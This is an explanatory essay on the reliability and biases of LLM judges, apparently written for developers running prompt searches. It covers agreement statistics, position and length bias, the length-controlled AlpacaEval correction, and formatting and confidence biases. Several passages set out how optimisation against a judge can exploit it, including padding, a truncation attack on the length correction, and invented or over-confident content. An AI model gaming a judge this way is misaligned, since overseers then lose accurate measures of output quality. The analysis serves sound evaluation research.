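Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.849 and a published kappa of 0.511, which is lower than the kappa we would expect if all verdicts were equally common. Without ties there are two possible verdicts, so chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.70. Norman and colleagues give a chance baseline of about one third, which fits three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), but that baseline would give an even higher kappa of 0.77.

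With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 means the judge matched people in about 67% of all comparisons, ties included. Counting ties therefore lowers agreement from 85% to 67%, which explains about half of the gap between 85% and the kappa of 0.511. The correction for chance explains the rest.

This estimate assumes that ties make up about a third of the verdicts. At the other extreme, if the judge never called a tie, people would have to call one in about 15% of comparisons to produce the same exact match and kappa. Ties would then explain 13 of the 34 points. So ties probably account for between two fifths and half of the gap.

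RewardBench supports this reading because its labels include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match there was 0.956, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if the two verdicts were equally common. The published kappa is 0.898.

The exact match and kappa figures for JudgeBench are less consistent with each other. They imply chance agreement of 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both judges matched over 95% of the same labels, so their chance agreement should be almost equal. The difference may be because the kappa calculation included some ties or unusable answers from the judges that exact match left out.

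Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but Norman and colleagues state that they raise it and offer this as the reason for the large gap on MT-Bench. If both raters use two labels equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time. If both use one label 90% of the time, they agree by chance 82% of the time. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 33%.

Norman and colleagues' appendix contains an extreme case. RewardBench's standard files list the better response first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. Chance agreement then equals the judge's observed agreement, so kappa is zero for every judge. After Norman and colleagues randomized the position of the better response, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

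For a prompt search, the 0.70 is in some ways more informative than the 0.511, because it measures how well the judge picks the better response when people have a preference. Random choices between two equally good summaries lower kappa but only add noise to the search. If the judge always chooses the more formal of the two, however, the search will drift towards formal summaries, even though people consider neither style better.

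### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A word count is perfectly reliable but is not thereby a valid measure of how good a summary is. A judge that always chose the first of two responses would have a test–retest reliability of 1, but its choices would not measure their quality.

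That judge would be an extreme case of position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the judge's input. Researchers measure this bias by presenting each pair of responses in both orders and calculating the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the judge prefers a different response when the order is reversed. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported flip rates of 25% to 50%. In their own tests, the average was about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

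| Judge | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Published position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The reliability figures are Krippendorff's alphas over three to five runs. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest alphas of the judges that Norman and colleagues reran, but also the two highest position biases. A fixed preference for one position makes verdicts easier to repeat, so these results are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call the pattern the "consistency–bias paradox".

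Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the share of verdicts won by response A, counted over both orders, is from 0.5. Their figures look too large for this definition. Qwen 3 8B's choice changed in 18.9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win 59.5% of the verdicts, which is a bias of 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. That figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares of verdicts, which is twice as large, or ties may have affected it. The flip rates do not depend on this definition, and they also show that Qwen's choices often depended on the order.

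Minimax M2.7 had nearly the same flip rate as Qwen on MT-Bench, but a position bias of only 0.020, because its flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Its lower test–retest reliability suggests that some of them would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. In a search, Minimax's flips would act mostly as noise.

Judges that are highly reliable at temperature 0 may be less reliable at other settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), as showing that judges repeat over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

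### Why judging both orders helps

Position bias can badly distort a search that always lists the new prompt's output first. Suppose the new and old prompts are equally good, but the judge favours the first response because of its position in 18.9% of pairs. The new prompt then wins 59.5% of the comparisons and the old one 40.5%, so every rewrite gets a 19-point lead from its position alone.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming first. If the judge gives a bonus b to whichever output comes first, and the new output would lead by d without that bonus, then its judged lead is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. If the absolute value of d is larger than b, the same output wins both times. Otherwise, each output wins once and the program records a tie.

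Judging each pair in both orders stops the position bonus from favouring either prompt, but it turns small differences in quality into ties and takes twice as many model calls. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many calls. The bonus then helps each prompt about equally often, so it adds noise to the scores.

Either way, a prompt gains nothing from the bias, because it affects the text of the output but not its position in the comparison. Position bias is therefore easier to remove than a preference for some feature of the text, which is present in either position. The bias doesn't fully cancel if its size depends on which text comes first. For example, a summary with a confident opening might sway the judge more when it is shown first. Pointwise judging avoids position bias because it scores each output separately.

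Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, testing both orders, running the judge at least three times and using at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. They would also require a position bias below 0.10 when test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95. These checks would detect an order effect, but a judge could pass all of them and still overrate a style. The verdicts in their position tests had almost no correlation with response length, but they did not test for other stylistic preferences.

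### What to compare a judge with when people disagree

Raw agreement of 80% between a judge and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree. Suppose every summary has a correct verdict, and each person gives it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 82% of summaries, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A judge that is as accurate as a person also agrees with any one of them 82% of the time, so disagreeing on the other 18% does not make it worse than a person.

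However, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. For example, a judge that was always right would agree with each person 90% of the time.

The figure also depends on whether the reference is one person or several. A majority vote of three such people is right 97% of the time. The same judge, with 90% accuracy, agrees with that vote on 88% of summaries, compared with 82% when the reference is one person. A developer therefore favors the judge unfairly by comparing its agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between two individuals.

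These calculations assume that each output has one correct verdict, which people sometimes miss. But for many outputs, more than one verdict is defensible. For example, a summary might leave out that the customer has complained twice before. Whether it contains "all important information" then depends on what counts as important, and the same person may consider both a pass and a fail reasonable.

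*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater considers more than one verdict reasonable. Researchers usually make the rater choose one anyway. The paper compares this forced choice with response sets, in which raters mark every verdict they consider defensible.

When raters must choose a single verdict, their choices don't show whether they would also have accepted the other one, and adding more raters doesn't solve this. Suppose 60% of raters pass a summary and 40% fail it. It could be that 60% believe only a pass is right and 40% believe only a fail is. But the same split would arise if 20% believed only a pass was right and the other 80% accepted either verdict and chose at random. In the first case 40% of raters consider a pass wrong, while in the second none do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced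 choices reveal the underlying opinions only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several verdicts seem right. One way to do this would be to add a "maybe" option for such cases.

When raters must choose a single verdict, people and LLMs may settle doubtful cases differently. If people tend to pass a borderline summary and the judge tends to fail it, they count as disagreeing even when both consider either verdict reasonable. Two raters may also choose the same verdict despite having different views of what is acceptable.

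This can change which judge looks best. In one test, Guerdan and colleagues had eight models rate online comments for toxicity. Mistral Small agreed best with people when the researchers compared response sets, but it came seventh when they compared forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with forced choices, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the worst case across the published study's 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge that Guerdan and colleagues selected by forced choice performed 31% worse than the one they selected by response sets.

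Some researchers avoid the majority vote by comparing the full distributions of human and judge ratings. Guerdan and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem if each rating still comes from a forced choice. They think the people who use the judge should decide how to treat doubtful cases. A content moderator may want to remove every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, whereas the energy supplier may accept any summary that its staff could reasonably use. The supplier would have to give both its staff and the judge that rule in their instructions before it could interpret their agreement.

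### Similar candidates for the same task

Even when people agree with each other, a judge's scores can correlate strongly with their grades overall while the judge often prefers the worse of two summaries. In an extreme case, a person grades two summaries of each of three complaints, giving 9 and 8 for an easy complaint, 6 and 5 for a harder one, and 3 and 2 for a very confusing one. The judge gives the same summaries 8 and 9, then 5 and 6, then 2 and 3. The correlation over all six summaries is 0.92, yet the judge prefers the worse summary of every complaint.

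In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. This helps explain why GPT-5's correlation with the reference scores was so much lower among responses to the same question. Landesberg also rescaled five judges' grades to match the reference scores more closely, keeping the grades in the same order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the judges' choices did not improve.

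How well a judge scores also depends on which outputs it is tested on. Of the four responses to each question in the main test, two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger model. This is fairly close to a prompt search, where the candidates share a model but have different instructions. Landesberg also had a deliberately unhelpful response to each question. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the judge's share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. A supplier that tests its judge on a mix of excellent summaries and nonsense will therefore overestimate how well the judge can choose between two competent prompts.

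Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the questions. For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within questions. GPT-5.2 did best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within questions, and got 69% of the possible gain. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, and got 19%. For all five judges, this share was within six points of the correlation within questions, as the normal model from the previous section predicts.

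Norman and colleagues also tested four of these judges. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest MT-Bench kappa of the four in their study, but the worst result in Landesberg's test. The reference labels may explain part of the difference. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality.

Coarse grading makes it harder to choose the best response. GPT-5 could give any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and in 99% of cases at least two responses shared the top grade. Pairwise judging sometimes helps. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. These pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated both shares of the gain.

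But pairwise judging did worse than pointwise grading when Landesberg used it to choose among four responses, comparing every possible pair. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible gain with pairwise comparisons and 26% with pointwise grades, and GPT-5 achieved 69% and 80%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 questions. GPT-5's pointwise result in the main test was 21%, so such figures depend heavily on how the test is set up.

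A prompt search has an advantage over a choice between single responses because it averages each prompt's scores over many tasks. Landesberg notes that overall agreement can be an adequate check when a judge compares whole systems by their averages. The normal model gives a rough estimate of how much averaging helps. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with quality among summaries of the same complaint, its errors are random, and one prompt is better than another by 0.3 standard deviations of the quality of such summaries. With one complaint, the judge favours the better prompt 52% of the time. With 200 complaints it does so 79% of the time, and with 1,000 complaints 96% of the time.

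Late in a search, the remaining prompts may be much closer in quality. If two prompts differ in quality by 0.05 standard deviations, the better one has a 55% chance of winning with 200 complaints. If the judge also overrates the worse prompt's style by 0.03 standard deviations of the judge's grades, that chance falls to 43% with 200 complaints and to 20% with 5,000.

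## Response length as a score and as a bias

Length is the best-known feature that LLM judges overrate, and a few words in a prompt can change it. Adding "Be thorough" lengthens nearly every output. Whether it also improves the outputs depends on why the longer ones score higher.

### Why a longer response can score higher

Suppose a complaint contains six facts that the energy supplier's staff need. A 25-word summary covers three of them, and a good 60-word summary covers all six.

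If the score is the word count, a search would soon find prompt instructions such as "be thorough" and "give examples", and then "write at least 2,000 words" or "repeat every point in different words". The summary improves until it contains all six facts, at about 60 words, and then gets worse because the staff have more to read. But the score keeps rising until the model reaches its output limit.

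An LLM judge may instead score longer summaries higher because they contain more of the facts. A search would then tend to select prompt edits that ask for content, such as "state the amount in dispute and what the customer wants". Score and quality would rise together and level off once the summary is complete. This is not a length bias, because extra words that add no facts would not raise the score.

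Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter responses that quality does not explain. A judge biased toward longer responses might prefer a 150-word summary to a shorter one that gives the same six facts without a polite introduction and a recap. A prompt search using this judge would find instructions such as "explain each point fully and end with a conclusion", which raise the score without improving quality.

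The same prompt edit, such as adding "Be thorough", may bring missing facts into a 25-word summary but only filler into a 60-word one. A search can therefore start by improving the summaries and go on to pad them while the score rises steadily.

### Training a model on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how far length could replace a reward model. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on three tasks: general questions, technical questions and dialogue. LLM evaluators then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The trained models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the comparisons with ordinary reward models, and 56%, 59% and 64% with a reward based only on length.

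That reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L and falls on either side. For the general questions, L was 156 tokens (words or parts of words). The training also penalised divergence from the original model. Without this penalty, the win rates were 53%, 58% and 51%, so the gain halved for general questions and almost disappeared for dialogue. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave similar win rates of 48%, 57% and 52%.

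Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. A prompt search that maximises a plain word count has no target or penalty, so it is closer to the versions that did worse. The LLM evaluators may also have favoured length, but this cannot fully explain the results, because on two of the tasks the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from the penalised training and still won less often.

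The same experiments show how a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the pairs of answers to general questions, but when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. The model learned little from most of the training pairs, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues then trained a language model on this reward, and only 2% of the increase in score remained when they compared answers of similar length. The figure was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

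Balancing the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation for general questions, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For dialogue, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares the tested model's response with a fixed baseline model's response and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's creators did not correct for length at first, because they had found similar biases in people.

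Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a prompt could exploit this. The baseline was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Telling the same model to "Answer with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information lowered it to 22.9%. Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% with the concise instruction, 24.4% with the detailed one, and 15.7% with neither, about the same as an older GPT-4 at 15.8%.

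These changes need not be pure bias, since a concise answer may leave out something useful. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m wins) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the sum in brackets into a probability. The terms are:

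- θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- ΔL is the length of the tested model's response minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so 100 extra words matter less when a response is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b adjusts for how the two models differ in their response to that difficulty.

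The length-controlled win rate drops the length term and averages over the instructions:

100 · average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

For example, if φ is 0.6 and the other terms are zero, a response two standard deviations longer than the baseline's has a 64% chance of winning before the length correction and 50% after it.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% under the two instructions, a difference of about 10 points instead of 41. Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07). The improvement suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did. It does not show that the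 corrected score measures quality alone, because the voters may also favour longer responses.

### Ways of measuring length bias

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the length difference and the verdict, but it cannot separate bias from a justified preference for fuller answers. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 54 of those 60 and on 24 of the other 40. The judge has then chosen the longer response 70 times, and the correlation does not distinguish the 54 choices that match people's preferences from the 16 that don't.

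*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when people prefer the longer response minus its accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. In the example, these accuracies are 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points. This definition treats people's choices as correct. If people chose some responses only because they were longer, an unbiased judge would disagree with them on those pairs and seem to prefer short responses. Some of the gap may also come from difficulty rather than bias, because pairs in which the shorter response is better may be harder to judge.

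Researchers can test a judge for length bias without relying on people's preferences by editing the responses. A padding test compares an answer with a longer version that adds no new facts. It measures bias only if the added text makes the answer neither better nor worse, since a clearer explanation or an extra mistake could also change the verdict. A truncation test compares a complete answer with a version that stops early. A judge should choose the complete answer, but one that always chose the longer text would also pass. The truncation test is therefore useful only alongside a padding test, to check that a judge that rejects padding still detects missing content.

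### Conflicting results from 2026

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both tests on five judges while comparing ways to reduce bias. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers averaging 64 words to 50 questions, then expanded them to an average of 178 words. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The truncation test used 25 answers, cut from an average of 485 words to 182.

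Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges as part of a larger study. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length differences and verdicts was below 0.011 for all 21 judges in the study.

| Judge | Padding bias, Soumik | Chose the complete answer, Soumik | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
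| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

Without ties, a bias of +0.44 means that Llama chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs. With only 50 pairs, the standard error of these scores is up to 0.14. The preference for longer answers is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance.

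The padding test is also flawed because 16 of its 50 intended expansions came out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer. The paper still contains the claim that all five judges preferred shorter answers, which its corrected scores contradict. That claim comes from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length. The corrected scores also depend on the judge's instructions, since GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 when it had to reason step by step.

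Part of the disagreement with Norman and colleagues may come from the response pairs being compared. In many MT-Bench pairs, the responses differ in quality, and that difference can decide the verdict whatever their length. In a padding test, the two responses have nearly the same content, so a small preference for length can decide the verdict. A prompt search near its end is more like the padding test, because the remaining prompts are often about equally good.

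Even so, correlations this close to zero are hard to believe if people's preferences vary with length. In the human labels for general questions that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, which is a correlation of about 0.11 if "longer" and "better" are each coded as yes or no. A judge that agreed with people on 85% of such pairs, with errors unrelated to length, would have a correlation of about 0.08, nearly eight times the highest value that Norman and colleagues report. To reach 0.01, the judge's errors would have to favour shorter answers by almost exactly enough to cancel the human preference.

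MT-Bench may differ from those labels, and Norman and colleagues do not report the correlation between length and its human verdicts. If that correlation is also near zero, the near-zero correlations they report for the judges are plausible. If it is 0.1 or more, judges that agree with people this often should show part of it, and a near-zero value would suggest a bias towards short responses or a problem in the calculation.

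Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders. If the program swapped the responses but kept the original sign of the length difference, a preference for the longer response would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, giving near-zero values for any judge. Their definition does not rule out this error, but there is no evidence that it happened. They intend to release every verdict, which would let others check.

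The values are also small compared with chance variation. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, twice the largest value in the study. A judge with no length preference would fall below 0.0103 in only about 39% of such tests. It is less surprising that all 21 judges did so because they saw the same comparisons and often agreed, so their results are not independent.

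Norman and colleagues contrast their correlations with 2023 studies in which, they say, such effects accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance. A correlation must be squared to give the share of variance it explains, so explaining 20% of the variance takes a correlation of about 0.45, while a correlation of 0.01 explains 0.01%. Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias need no longer be a main concern with standard pairwise instructions, but they tested only one set of instructions and warn against applying the result to others. The energy supplier would learn more from a padding test on its own summaries than from either study.

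### When the longer answer says more but is wrong

Extra content can be false, which neither a word count nor a padding test detects. Zou and colleagues studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, a photograph shows a park bench with no visible name. One answer correctly says that the park cannot be identified, and the other gives a name supposedly read on the bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model correctly answered that the image showed no name when asked the question directly.

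They call this informativeness bias. To measure it, they asked GPT-4o, without showing it the image, which answer in each pair offered more explanation, context or detail. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a gap of 59.0 points. Its length bias, measured the same way, was 32.9 points.

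Zou and colleagues also repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains only part of the preference.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect how hard the pairs were to judge. When people preferred the less informative answer, it was often because the other answer contained an error that a judge could find only by checking the image. GPT-4o also both labelled the informative answers and judged the pairs, so it may have favoured the same features both times. But other judges showed gaps of more than 50 points under GPT-4o's labels, so this overlap cannot fully explain the gap.

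Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first write a corrected version of the two answers and then compare each answer with it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, but a gap of 44.8 points remained.

These results concern images, and judges of text may check facts more reliably. If the supplier's judge has a similar weakness, a search could find the instruction "explain the likely cause of the problem". The summaries would then include causes that the customer never mentioned. The summaries would not have to be longer, because an invented cause can replace a true but less interesting detail.

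### Why a good ranking of models does not protect a search

AlpacaEval's uncorrected ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's, even though one sentence in a prompt could move a model's win rate by many points. Both can be true because models differ greatly in ability, so a length bonus of a few points rarely puts a weak model above a strong one. Better models may also write fuller answers.

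In a prompt search, the same model writes every output, so quality usually varies much less than it does between models, but length may not. Suppose the quality of different models has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a judge's length bonus, which is independent of quality, has a standard deviation of 3 points. Ignoring noise, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96. If the quality of the candidate prompts has a standard deviation of only 1 point and the length bonus is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.32, and the length bonus accounts for 90% of the winning prompt's lead on average.

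The result is worse if padding also makes the outputs less useful. With a correlation of −0.5 between the length bonus and quality, the covariance between quality and score is negative, so the top-scoring prompt is below average in quality, even though the judge could still rank models almost perfectly.

### How a search can get around a length correction

A search can use a corrected score by treating each prompt as a separate "model" in the regression. But φ then describes how verdicts and length relate in the outputs that prompt produces, and a prompt can change that relationship.

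Dubois and colleagues showed this by attacking their own length correction. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate, without extra protection, was 25.9%. Nearly all the short responses lost, and the regression attributed the losses to length, so it predicted that these responses would have done well at full length. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected one.

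For the energy supplier, the equivalent prompt would be "If the complaint is hard to summarise, write only 'See complaint'". The useless summaries would all be short, so correcting for length would offset some of their losses.

The opposite failure can occur when every output is longer by about the same amount. Suppose the baseline summaries are all close to 60 words and a search finds the prompt "write exactly 150 words". The length term is then almost constant, so the regression cannot separate it from the prompt's general advantage, θ. Because φ is penalised, the regression tends to attribute the difference to θ, and the corrected score keeps much of the length bonus. AlpacaEval's responses vary more in length, which makes the two effects easier to separate.

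Even there, an instruction to give more detail raised the corrected win rates of five of the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested. Claude 2.1 gained 5.0 points, compared with 8.7 before the correction. The extra detail may have been useful, or the regression may have missed some of the bias, but a search would adopt the instruction in either case.

Another correction averages the win rates for longer and shorter responses separately, but the truncation attack raised that score by 40.8 points. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) proposes AdapAlpaca, which compares each response with a reference response in the same length range, so padding brings no advantage over a shorter reference. But if the judge prefers informative answers, a search can still raise the score by fitting more claims, true or false, into the same length.

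A length correction can also remove a difference that matters. The supplier's staff have limited time, so they may be right to prefer a complete 60-word summary to a complete 150-word one. A score that estimates how the two would compare at equal length leaves out this advantage. It may also overrate a 25-word summary that left out half of the facts.

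## Judges that reward style, familiar text and empty phrases

A judge's bias can steer a prompt search only if prompts can change the feature that the judge misvalues. For example, a prompt can change the length of its outputs but not their position in a comparison. The table applies the same test to other biases.

| What the judge misvalues | Can a prompt change it? | Example for the complaint summaries |
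|---|---|---|
| Headings, bullet points and bold type | Yes, with one instruction | "Use headings and bold text" |
| Confident wording | Yes | "State the cause directly" |
| Citations and signs of authority | Yes | "Refer to the relevant regulation" |
| Tidy text that contains an error | Yes, indirectly | "Present the events as a clear sequence" |
| Authorship by the judge's own model | Not if one model writes every output | None |
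| Text that resembles the judge's own | Partly | "Write in the style of an AI assistant" |
| Phrases with no content | Yes | "Reply only with 'Summary:'" |

Some of these features can raise the score only once, while length can keep raising it for much longer. If a judge gives an extra half point for bullet points, the first prompt with an instruction to use them gains half a point on the others. Once every surviving prompt has that instruction, the bonus no longer affects the ranking, although the instruction stays in the final prompt.

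### Formatting and confident wording

Soumik tested the effect of formatting with 50 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. Five judges compared each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

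People may also find Markdown easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it at a similar rate, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human choices, the margin of error is about 13 points, so 73% is not clearly above the human rate.

The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in every comparison about mathematics. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Headings and lists may make a calculation easier to follow, so some of the preference for Markdown on technical questions may be justified.

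A preference for Markdown would not be justified if the energy supplier's complaints system displays plain text. Staff would see stray asterisks and number signs, while a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro would favour the prompt that produced them.

Confident wording can do more damage because it can change what a summary claims. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test that pairs a plain correct answer with a confident wrong one. In one pair, the wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. A judge could choose that answer because of its tone or because it doesn't know the truth. Measuring the bias therefore requires comparing the judge's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the same answers without the added confidence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered answers for this reason. It tested for twelve biases,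 including biases towards assertive wording and attractive formatting, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them.

In a complaint summary, "The customer believes the meter is faulty" is accurate, but "The meter is faulty" sounds more decisive. If the judge rewards the second version, a search may find a prompt that makes the model report customers' suspicions as facts.

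### Citations, emotional tone and claims of approval

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, applied nine bias tests from an earlier benchmark, CALM, to judges from 2024 and 2026. A judge first compares a better answer with a worse one. It then compares them again after a single change, such as a fake citation, an emotional tone or a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The judge also sees the original pair twice, because it may change its verdict for no reason. For most of the tests, the bias is

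E = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simple repetition

If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, E is 8 points. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for E lies above 5 points.

The result also depends on which answer receives the cue. CALM adds fake citations to the worse answer. This detects judges that reward citations, but a judge that penalizes them would still choose the better answer and seem unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added citations to the better answer as well.

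If the judge rewards citations, the search may favour summaries that mention regulations unrelated to the complaint, and if it penalises them, summaries may lose useful references to the customer's contract. A program can catch some invented sources by checking that they exist, as Lumer and colleagues did for the links in their research agent's reports, but it cannot easily check whether a real regulation applies.

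CALM puts the claim about what most people prefer in the judge's instructions, which a candidate prompt cannot change. A candidate prompt could make every summary end with "Checked by a senior case handler", but this CALM test doesn't show how judges would react to such a claim inside an answer.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. They cost about 37 times less than the LLM judges of 2026, so they may appeal to developers whose searches need thousands of verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful version, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and it chose the worse answer more often than the better one.

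A search with such a judge would favour neutral wording. This may suit complaint summaries, but it could also leave out that a customer is frightened of losing their heating.

### Tidy answers with errors in them

If an LLM judge penalizes errors less when the writing is tidy, a prompt search can favor prompts that make the writing tidier without removing the errors.

CALM's test for this starts with two correct solutions to a problem, one clearer than the other. It then adds an error to the reasoning in the clearer solution but leaves the final answer unchanged. The judge should switch to the other solution. If it doesn't, it has either missed the error or given it too little weight. Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on 500 math and science problems.

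Soumik's study also included 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. With basic instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to choose the better response in about 17% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 26% and Llama 3.3 70B in 34%. These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often the models preferred the worse response.

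*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the writing. When a search uses a judge's explanations to rewrite prompts, the rewriting model may get no feedback about factual errors. If the judge overlooks a wrong date in a polished summary, the error doesn't lower the score or appear in the explanation.

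### Does a judge prefer its own outputs?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLMs could recognise their own summaries of news articles and preferred them to other summaries. The models that recognised their own text more reliably also preferred it more strongly. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge may choose its own summaries because they are better, and that a simple win rate cannot distinguish this from bias.

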